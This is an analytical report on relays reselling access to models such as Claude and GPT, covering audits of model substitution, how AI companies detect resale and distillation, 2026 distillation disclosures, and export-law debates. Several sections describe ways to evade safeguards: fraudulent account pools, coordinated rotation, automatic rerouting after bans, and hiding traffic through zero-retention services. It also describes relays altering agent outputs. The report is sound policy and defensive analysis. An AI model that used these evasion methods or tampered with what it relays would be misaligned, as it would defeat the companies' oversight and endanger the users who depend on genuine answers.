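The most recent audit covers models much closer to today's best. In *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays selling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. The researchers compared each relay's answers with those from the official API, using questions that the real models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often miss.

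Seven of the ten cheap relays gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten others. In the worst case, Claude Opus 5 got every question right through Anthropic and 41% right through the relay. The sample is small, and a gap this large between the groups would turn up about 7% of the time even if price made no difference. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six relays failed again, three that had failed passed, and two that had passed failed.

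Passing a test is weak evidence that a relay serves the model it claims, because the relay can send some requests to that model and the rest to a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) calls this mixed routing. Wu and colleagues simulated it by replacing some of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. Their test detected the change in 78% of simulations when half the answers came from Luna, but in only 4% when a quarter did.

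A failure does not prove fraud either, because a relay can get worse answers from the genuine model if it adds its own instructions to each request or refuses more questions.

Wu and colleagues also found that, for one short question, three relays reported more than 4,400 input tokens, while the official API counted 36. The extra tokens may have come from hidden instructions or false accounting. The researchers could check the account balance at one of those relays, and it showed that they had been charged for the extra tokens.

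These relays aren't a good sample of the Chinese market. The researchers sent all their requests from the United States and considered only services with an English website that accepted a credit card or PayPal, which excludes the typical Taobao seller. Zhang and colleagues studied services closer to that market, but the models they tested are now old. Both audits suggest that a fair number of relay customers get something worse than they paid for, though both also found relays that seemed to deliver the real model. Fewer people therefore get frontier models from relays than use relays, but nobody knows how many fewer.

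### What payments reveal

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspected of Chinese links rose above their normal level in the days after an American AI company released a new model.

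Chainalysis sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools and services, so it benefits if governments see the relay market as a cryptocurrency problem. Its own survey suggests that most of the market doesn't use cryptocurrency, since 60 of the 100 services didn't accept it. Payments through WeChat and Alipay leave no public record for an outside firm to trace, although the payment companies and the Chinese government can presumably see them.

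The jump after a new release could equally reflect Chinese AI companies rushing to copy the model or ordinary curiosity, since programmers everywhere try new models in the week they appear. Chainalysis acknowledges that its data can't confirm the cause, and a wallet with suspected links to China could belong to a hobbyist, a reseller or an AI laboratory.

The company also describes relays as a way around American export controls and says the US government bars people in China from using Claude and ChatGPT. But the restriction comes mostly from the AI companies' own terms, not export law.

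### Why people buy, and what they risk

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says people use relays to get cheap tokens, avoid regional restrictions, and in some cases collect data for distillation. A German developer can use Claude legally but may still prefer to pay a relay 14 cents for a dollar's worth of it. That developer helps the relay operator break Anthropic's rule against reselling but doesn't evade any regional limit.

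Price probably matters to many of the barred customers too. If Anthropic opened its service to China at full price, a student in Wuhan might well keep using a relay. Some of the relay market exists because operators can get access for less than the AI companies charge, and that part would remain if the limits disappeared. So the size of the market doesn't measure how badly regional limits are failing.

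The low prices still weaken the case that a regional limit can work by making access expensive, since someone in a barred country can pay less than a customer in a permitted one. However, an account relay exposes its users to risks that a Smart DNS customer doesn't face.

The most serious risk is loss of privacy. A programmer who uses a coding agent through a relay may be handing over an employer's source code, internal documents and perhaps passwords. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency, warned developers that relays could lead to privacy breaches and illicit trading of data (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). American agencies object to the same relays for helping Chinese companies copy American models.

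Sharing an account may also expose customers' text to one another. AI companies store recently processed text so that repeated requests cost less, and they normally keep each customer's stored text separate. When a relay puts many people behind one key, their stored text may no longer be kept separate. A customer could then submit a guess at someone else's text and tell from the bill whether it had already been stored. *KeyPooling* tested 28 popular models on OpenRouter, a legitimate aggregator, and found this weakness in 12, while most of the other tests were inconclusive.

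A relay can alter answers as well as record them, which is dangerous if the customer's software acts on them automatically. For example, an operator could insert a command that installs malicious software. Wu and colleagues examined 3,332 answers to harmless requests about code and found no such additions. But four relays returned instructions to use a software tool when the request had forbidden it. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found malicious changes when AI agents worked through relays.

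Some relays also shut down, and customers who have paid an anonymous seller in advance then have little hope of a refund. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. Operating an unregistered relay is illegal in China, although Qian says small operators usually escape punishment.

Scientists have taken these risks too. Zhang and colleagues found 187 research papers that used at least one of the 17 services. Peer-reviewed journals or conferences had accepted 116 of them. Most of the researchers worked in places such as China, where the official service wasn't available. Some of the papers may report results for GPT or Gemini that came from a different model.

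How much these risks deter people depends on what they want from the model. A bank with confidential records has good reason to avoid an anonymous relay, while a student making a game may not care who reads the code. A company that wants answers for distillation has few secrets to lose, but it needs the genuine model. It can run much the same tests as the researchers and switch relays if one fails.

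## How AI companies detect resold access and mass copying

An AI company can see the volume, timing and wording of requests from an account relay, the IP addresses they come from, and who pays for the accounts, even though it can't see the relay's customers. Accounts controlled by one relay operator tend to behave differently from the same number of accounts held by unconnected people.

AI companies use the same evidence to look for distillation. The two problems overlap because Chinese AI companies, which can't openly buy access to Claude, often collect its answers through relays.

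### Signs of a relay

Volume is the easiest sign to measure. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. New users usually try a few questions first, but a relay operator with a $200 subscription wants to sell all of it from the first day.

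Request volume alone can be misleading. Constant use of an account might once have suggested that several people were sharing it, but it may now come from one programmer running a coding agent, which sends a request at every step and may work through the night.

Comparing accounts with each other gives better evidence than examining each one alone. An account that sends 50 requests a day is unremarkable. If 200 such accounts share three payment cards, send their requests in strict rotation and all go quiet in the same minute, they are unlikely to belong to 200 unrelated people. Anthropic described a similar case in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Accounts it linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shared payment methods, had identical patterns of use and sent requests at coordinated times, which suggested that software was dividing the work among them.

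The requests can also reveal a common purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its findings with complete reasoning. Any business might send that once, but when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all exercising the same narrow skill, someone is probably building a training set. Another sign is a request for the reasoning the model produces before its answer, because a model trained on another model's outputs learns more from the reasoning than from the answer alone. Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, to recognise both signs.

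Network addresses are still useful, but more for linking accounts than for locating people. If 40 accounts connect through one server, that link is useful wherever the server is. Team Cymru gave AI companies the addresses of the relays it had found, according to Markovic. But operators can move to new addresses, and some connect through household internet lines, where a block may also cut off the household.

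Detection is harder when the AI company keeps less information. Some business customers use a "zero data retention" service, under which the company doesn't store their requests, so nobody can search them later for repeated prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The platform sent their traffic through the United States to get past the regional block and used a zero-retention service to hide the content.

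### Tracing accounts to a company

Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts so that it can act against all of them together. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers through request metadata. Metadata from another group matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own services.

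Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions. Outsiders can't easily check them because Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. The detail in its account makes a wholesale mistake unlikely, but a relay's traffic can come from many customers, so the number of requests attributed to each company is less certain than the company's involvement.

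### The disclosures of 2026

In its first count, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, to three companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Other American companies made similar complaints that month. Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access limits.

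In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running coordinated campaigns to copy American models. The memo refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Kratsios also argued that copying lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The government planned to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate. Lawfare's writers doubted that this would worry Chinese developers much.

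The NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory in September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also accuse the companies of copying OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models. The complaint therefore doesn't rest on Anthropic's evidence alone, though the agencies may have relied partly on what American AI companies told them.

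Some of the advisory's details are wrong. It dates one period of copying by DeepSeek, for its R1 and V3 models, to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models copied in that period. Those models came out in August and September 2025. This doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates.

Anthropic's second report, also in September, gave much larger numbers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot, both between May and July. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days, 3.4 million to Z.ai over 17 days and 400,000 to the phone maker Xiaomi over 20 days. These add up to about 190 million. Anthropic also accused MiniMax and SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, but gave no totals for them.

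This seems to be the source of the "nearly 200 million" exchanges that The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says Anthropic "intercepted". "Intercepted" is misleading because Anthropic counted exchanges it had observed, and Claude had answered a great many of them. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to help train three versions of its Qwen models.

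The rise from 16 million to 190 million could mean that copying grew, that detection improved, or both. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba also changed substantially within a few months. In an earlier letter to two senators, Anthropic blamed Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June, Tom's Hardware reported. Either the traffic increased enormously in the summer or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba. The totals include only what Anthropic found, so they don't show what share of the copying it missed.

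#### Exchanges per account

The average number of exchanges per account gives a rough idea of how conspicuous each account was. The averages below use figures from Anthropic's two reports.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | Not given | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 a day |
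| Z.ai, collecting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 a day |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 a day |
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 a day |

A limit of 500 exchanges a day would have caught the average Alibaba account on its busiest day but missed the average account in the three other campaigns for which a daily figure is available. It would also have caught some honest programmers. Usage also varied a lot, which the averages don't show. In the February report, Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of more than 3,400 per account.

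The Moonshot accounts in the last row would have been especially hard to spot from their content, but they were connected by the network behind them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly sending some of its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. These were real people's questions, with none of the repetition of a training set, and six a day is fewer than many ordinary users ask.

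#### Replies from the accused

Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond in September either, according to a Reuters story in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). News agencies often publish within hours of asking, so the lack of a response is not an admission. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy did respond to the White House memo, calling its claims "pure slander".

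Some people also question how much of this should be called theft. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, places the February accusations in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Anthropic accepts that the technique is legitimate. It objects to distillation done secretly, on a huge scale and without permission, usually through fake accounts. The fake accounts matter most for enforcing a regional limit, since they would break the rules even if nobody trained a model on the answers.

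### Innocent users who look like relays

Relay accounts are probably a small minority, so even an accurate detector can flag more innocent users than guilty ones. Suppose an AI company has 10 million accounts, of which relays control 10,000, and its detector catches 95% of the relay accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (These figures are invented.) The detector will flag 9,500 relay accounts and 99,900 innocent ones, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts will be innocent.

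| Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | Relay accounts caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 999 | 90% |

Catching more relays would barely help, because only 500 are left to catch. The company has to reduce the error rate among innocent users, in this example to about one in 10,000, before it can be fairly confident about any one flag.

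Combining several signs reduces the error rate, but less than one might hope, because innocent users can show several at once. A university might pay for 300 students' accounts with one card. The students would connect through the same campus network and might send nearly identical prompts just before an assignment deadline. Their accounts would then resemble a relay in payment, address, timing and content. A reviewer who looked up the university could quickly see that the accounts were legitimate, but an automatic system might not.

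The company's response to a flag matters as much as the flag's error rate. Anthropic can require an identity check when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This gives innocent users a way to keep their accounts, but in the example with a 1% error rate, 99,900 innocent people would have to show ID. If 5% of them couldn't or wouldn't, about 5,000 would lose access. Some relay accounts would stay open, because sellers supply accounts that have already passed the check.

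The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, to make them less useful for training. This could be worse than a ban for customers flagged by mistake, because they may never notice the slightly worse answers and so wouldn't know to complain. The tactic may also not work well on actual copiers, since the agencies say Chinese companies have sophisticated ways of checking the quality of what they collect.

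Anthropic also has measures that don't require it to decide which customers are breaking the rules. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful to anyone trying to copy the model. Honest customers can no longer read the full reasoning either, but the change doesn't close anyone's account.

The rate of wrongful suspensions is harder to establish. Anthropic's September report on its work against distillation gives the number of accounts in several campaigns, but not how many suspensions were mistakes, how many users appealed or how many appeals succeeded. The complaints WIRED found came from people in China, whom Anthropic's terms already barred, so those complaints aren't evidence of errors. Outsiders also can't calculate an error rate from public complaints, because they can't tell which complainants were reselling access.

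### Reported delays to Chinese models

In late November 2026, several outlets reported that American safeguards against distillation were slowing Chinese AI companies. If so, detection has slowed them when geofences and phone checks apparently had not. Much of this coverage is based on a Reuters story of 26 November and reporting by The Information, and some of it overstates the evidence.

The best-known claim is that blocks delayed GLM-5.5, a very large model from Z.ai. Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release it in November and had fallen behind, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. One of them said tougher safeguards were partly to blame. The News International restated this as fact, saying the blocks had already held up development, but the claim depends on that one anonymous person. Cornelißen (2026),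 in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, also warns that all the claims about the delays come from insiders.

A second claim, reported by The News International, is that DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally in October that losing all access to distillation could leave them nine months behind the best American models, up from roughly three to six. The article doesn't name a source. The estimate may come from Reuters or The Information, but without the original report it should be treated as unconfirmed.

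Even if the estimate is genuine, it is a forecast about a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened. It would also mean that distillation put DeepSeek only three to six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Losing that time would be a serious handicap for a company selling AI models, but so short a lead doesn't fit well with the agencies' view that copying is the core of these companies' strategy.

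#### Separating blocks from chip rules

The same stories covered the November rule on remote access to chips, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips abroad. Some of the reported delays are unrelated to detection.

| Reported effect | Cause given | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Partly safeguards against distillation | One person who spoke to Reuters |
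| GLM-5.5 could slip to early 2027 or later | The chip rule | One person who spoke to Reuters |
| Moonshot's work slowed | Safeguards against distillation | One person familiar with Moonshot, who spoke to Reuters |
| Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027 | Complete loss of computing abroad | Insiders |
| DeepSeek's lag could grow to nine months | Complete loss of distillation | No source named |

GLM-5.5 was due in November and should have been nearly finished when the chip rule took effect on the 19th. The rule therefore can't explain much of the delay up to then, unless Z.ai changed its plans in anticipation. The safeguards are a plausible cause, but so are the engineering problems that commonly delay large models. Z.ai has also begun running its own data centre on Chinese chips, and the change of hardware may have caused delays too.

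Computing seems to be the larger worry for Moonshot. According to Cornelißen, The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. The projected delay to Kimi K4 assumes that Moonshot loses all its computing abroad, so it is not evidence about detection.

Future delays will be harder to attribute to either restriction because the two affect each other. A company with fewer copied answers needs more computing power to reach the same standard, and a shortage of chips makes copying more valuable. Anthropic also argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. If GLM-5.5 comes out in March 2027, for example, nobody will be able to say how many weeks of delay each restriction caused.

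#### Moving to another model

There is better evidence that safeguards changed which models Chinese companies copied. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable 5's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but its account is specific.

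Moonshot seems to have done something similar. The person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, and that Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes. Constantin notes that Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Both moves, like the Beijing founder's switch from Claude Code to Codex, helped Anthropic more than they helped keep frontier models out of China. The safeguards also didn't fully protect Fable 5. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from it to train Kimi K3.

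### How quickly banned users return

Closing accounts stops an operator only until it replaces them. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with throwaway email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. From May to July, it still averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. The joint advisory describes software that makes such switches automatically when one route to a model stops working.

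Smaller operators also regain access after bans. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform and worked with partners to take down its relay networks. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists, meanwhile, continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no record of their requests.

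These examples may make enforcement look weaker than it is, because operators who give up after the first ban are less likely to become case studies. Anthropic doesn't say how many banned operators never return. Bans also make a relay harder to run, since new accounts need phone numbers and payment cards, and repeated closures will annoy customers. Large AI companies can keep closing accounts more easily than a small relay operator can keep replacing them.

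Detection also needs to be fast because closing an account doesn't take back the answers Claude has already given. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a ban after tens of millions of exchanges may come too late to prevent much of the benefit. In February Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But when Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

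A developer can also get Claude's answers without sending it any requests. Qian had heard that relay operators sold records of their customers' conversations, but couldn't verify it. Anthropic now says that SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged them. It also believes that MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company to gather such records itself. The users in these cases may be programmers making ordinary requests, and Anthropic would not be able to tell from their behaviour that someone was saving the answers to train another model.

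## What it would mean to enforce a regional limit

Alibaba kept collecting more than a million answers a day from Claude after Anthropic had banned thousands of its accounts. A start-up founder in Beijing, on the other hand, switched to a rival model within days of losing access. Whether Anthropic is enforcing its regional limit depends partly on what one expects enforcement to achieve, and there are at least four standards to choose from:

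1. Total exclusion: no barred user ever gets an answer.
2. No use at scale: a few barred users get in, but none can collect answers in bulk.
3. Deterrence: evasion costs more than it is worth to most of the people the rule bars.
4. Legal compliance: the AI company has done what the law requires, whoever gets in.

What it means to enforce a regional limit also depends on whom the limit is meant to stop. A student may want a coding assistant, a rival developer may want ten million answers for distillation, and an attacker may need only 50 answers to break into a hospital's network.

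### One leak rate, three users

Suppose 5% of attempts to open an account from a barred country succeed, each attempt costs $5, and a successful account supplies 1,000 answers before the company closes it. These figures are invented, though the accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges. A barred user would then need an average of 20 attempts to get each working account.

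| | Student | Distillation | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers needed | 1,000 | 10 million | 50 |
| Working accounts needed | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Average cost if 5% of attempts succeed | $100 | $1 million | $100 |
| Average cost if 0.1% of attempts succeed | $5,000 | $50 million | $5,000 |

At a 5% leak rate, most students would probably give up. A coding agent can use 1,000 answers in a few days, and $100 is a lot to pay for that when other models are free. A company that trains large models could easily afford the $1 million it would need. Cutting the leak rate to 0.1% would hinder the company, which would then need $50 million and have to make ten million sign-up attempts unnoticed. The attacker would pay at most $5,000, which is little compared with a large ransom.

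The harm differs even more than the cost. If 100,000 students try once each, 5,000 get in and receive help with their code. If 100 attackers try once each, five get in, and one may be enough to shut down a hospital. An attacker who spends $300 on 60 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting in at least once. This assumes the attempts are independent, which is only roughly true, since the company may start to recognise the attacker and the attacker may learn from each failure.

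Account relays weaken the deterrent for students because a relay operator absorbs the failed attempts and can sell access in small amounts. In this example, a student could buy 50 answers for $5.

### Which standard suits which user

| Standard | Student | Distillation | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exclusion | Not met, and hardly necessary | Not met, and stricter than necessary | Not met, though nothing less would stop a determined attacker |
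| No use at scale | Beside the point | The right test, and not met in mid-2026 | No protection |
| Deterrence | The right test, but cheap relays undermine it | Weak against a well-funded company | Weak |
| Legal compliance | Usually met | Usually met | Usually met |

Anthropic bars all three users with one rule, but it needs different measures against each. A phone check is a reasonable way to deter students. Stopping distillation requires detection across many accounts. Against the attacker, the most useful measure is probably a safeguard that stops the model from giving anyone dangerous answers, because an attacker in Ohio can do as much damage as one in a barred country.

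The last row of the table is marked "usually met" because most regional limits on AI models are the companies' own terms. A company that enforces its own terms loosely has generally broken no law, so legal compliance is weak evidence of how many barred people are getting access. It would be stronger evidence if export law required companies to check.

### What export law expects a company to know

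The rules on advanced chips show what such a duty might look like. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on data centres applies when a seller has "knowledge" that its chips will give restricted companies significant computing power. Export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company wilfully avoids the facts.

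The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) recommends that chip sellers thoroughly check the corporate structure and headquarters of customers and end users. A legal briefing on Mondaq advises sellers to identify a customer's parent company before shipping anything, because knowing the customer's location isn't enough.

If the same duty applied to AI models, a geofence log showing that a customer connected from Singapore would be a poor defence if the customer's parent was in China and the AI company had never asked about ownership. A company that had searched the registers, questioned the customer and been lied to would have a much better defence. That standard demands more than geofencing but less than total exclusion. The standard wouldn't cover every case, because BIS can impose civil penalties for some export violations even when the seller didn't know.

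#### Whether the duty extends to models

The June 2026 order assumed that export law already covers access to a model. The order was a letter to a single company, like the one BIS sent Nvidia in 2022, and Bloomberg published it on 16 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the government had some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but that restricting every foreigner in the world on those grounds was unprecedented.

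Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two reasons to doubt that using a model counts as receiving an export. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make ordinary use of a model a release of it.

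The government could reply that distillation is no longer a remote possibility, given the millions of exchanges that Anthropic has reported. The essay also considers a suggestion by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that individual answers might count as controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any such answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

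Under the terms for lifting the restrictions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). None of these terms requires Anthropic to sort customers by nationality, as the order effectively had.

Congress may settle the question. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, compares the two versions of the Remote Access Security Act in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The version that passed the House seems broad enough to let BIS control access to AI models. The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only when the user has certain ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS wants the Senate to include managed services for training models, and says that if Congress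 does extend the law to model access, it should clearly define what BIS can control.

Such a duty could extend to the AI company's customers. Greenberg Traurig warns that a business might need controls on any internal tool or agent that sends requests to a restricted model if foreign employees can use it, even indirectly.

### The case that limits backfire

Qian argues that every check American AI companies have added has created a market for evading it. A block makes access harder, which creates a business for anyone who can make it easier. This market also causes harm unrelated to AI, because criminals can reuse stolen cards and other people's identities for ordinary fraud.

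Her most serious objection is that a regional limit undermines safety by pushing many harmless people onto account relays, where dangerous users can hide among them. An AI company protects the public partly by monitoring what people do with its models, identifying them, and banning those who misuse the models. When people use a relay, the company sees the relay's operator instead of the user. Someone planning a biological attack could use the same relay as a student, and spread the work over several accounts so that each request looked harmless.

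The best reply to Qian's objection is that dangerous people would hide anyway. If Anthropic opened Claude to China, an attacker still wouldn't register under a real name. The attacker would have fewer people to hide among, but perhaps not many fewer, since a lot of customers use relays for their low prices. The objection still counts against anyone who treats bans as a strong defence against attackers.

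Limits also shut out people who mean no harm. If one in 10,000 would-be users in a barred country is dangerous (again an invented figure), a limit that works perfectly excludes 9,999 harmless people for each dangerous one. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the June order also cut off businesses and government users in friendly countries, without warning or any contractual remedy. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch". The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that controls without published criteria or notice encourage companies to game them or comply selectively.

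A defender of limits can answer that these complaints are about a sudden, secret order, and that a published rule covering a few countries would give everyone time to plan. That answers the allies' complaints, but the rule would still exclude the harmless majority in China. Excluding them is justified only if the limit seriously hinders the few who are dangerous, or if it's reasonable to restrict a whole country's access to an important technology.

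### The case for friction

Defenders of limits can accept nearly all of Qian's evidence and still disagree with her. Her research also shows that a relay can be a bad substitute for a proper account. Operators swap models, keep records of conversations and sometimes inflate usage. Some of the extra usage is a side effect of evasion, because a relay that keeps switching accounts loses the discount for recently processed text, and its customers repeatedly pay full price for the same text.

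A student can put up with a model that might change or disappear without notice, but a carmaker can't sensibly build its customer service on one. A limit can therefore keep a frontier model out of a country's banks, factories and public services even when thousands of individuals there are using it. That is a substantial effect if the aim is to stop a rival economy from depending on American models or benefiting fully from them.

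Legal exposure also matters to companies with American customers, offices or investors. A Chinese multinational with such ties has reason to worry about being caught, and its lawyers may forbid workarounds that its engineers would be willing to use. A relay operator who sells access to strangers for yuan has much less reason to worry about an American lawsuit.

Sceptics can object that these pressures work best on cautious, law-abiding companies, which were never the main danger. That is largely right about attackers, who need little from the model and already expect legal trouble. It is less convincing about distillation, because the companies doing it need large quantities of genuine answers for months and have products and reputations to protect. But Alibaba is a large international company, and by Anthropic's account the risk didn't stop it.

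### Identity checks for every user

An AI company could require photo ID from everyone. Suppose that in the earlier example this raised the cost of each attempt from $5 to $50 and left the success rate at 5%. Distillation would cost $10 million instead of $1 million, which might make a smaller developer reconsider. The attacker would still pay only $1,000.

ID checks would place a heavy burden on honest users. If a company had 300 million users and 5% of them couldn't or wouldn't show ID, 15 million people would lose access. The company or its contractor would also hold a large collection of identity documents that criminals would want to steal. The checks would still miss people who use the model through another company's product.

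A company that knows its customers can cut off some of them without cutting off all. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka notes that privacy-protecting choices can leave a company with "no surgical option when the government demands one". If Anthropic had recorded every user's nationality by June, most Americans could probably have kept access to Fable 5. But those records would also make it easier for a government to order such exclusions.

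### Vetting duties for cloud companies

The US government has considered placing the duty on companies that rent out computing power. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

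The proposal concerned computing power, not access to finished models, but it might have helped against relays. A relay needs a server, and companies hosting relays in the United States would have had to identify the foreign customers renting their machines. A relay operator could have avoided the rule by renting a server from a company in another country, though that might have looked more suspicious to the AI company.

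Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, pointed out that the proposed rule covered content delivery networks, proxy services and services that look up domain names. American sellers of Smart DNS and VPNs might therefore have had to check foreign customers' identities before selling them a $5 subscription. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition could cover virtually any online service that lets users enter information. It also said the government had no substantial evidence that the rule would work.

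BIS took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024 and doesn't appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn it. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in a copy from March 2025.

The November 2026 chip rule is narrower, since it applies only to large amounts of computing for companies tied to certain countries. This avoids checking every foreigner who rents a small server and focuses on where most of the computing power is. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips remotely, which would increase China's supply of advanced computing by about 60%. But the rule would miss nearly all relays, because forwarding text requires only an ordinary server with no advanced chips.

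### Release to vetted customers

An AI company can instead admit only customers it has already approved. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

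The administration approved customers case by case, and reportedly wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals got access. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* notes that the criteria for approval were unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary. But OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses.

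Vetted release comes closer to total exclusion than anything else an AI company can do short of switching the model off. Relay operators have no public sign-up page to attack, and a short customer list makes odd behaviour easier to spot. The weak point is the people inside each approved organisation. If OpenAI had approved 50 partners and each had let 200 employees use the model, 10,000 people would have had access, few of whom OpenAI would have vetted individually.

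The government accepted a similar risk with Claude Mythos 5. When it partly relaxed the June order, it exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, Tech Policy Press reports. It relied on the organisations to judge their own staff instead of restricting access by nationality.

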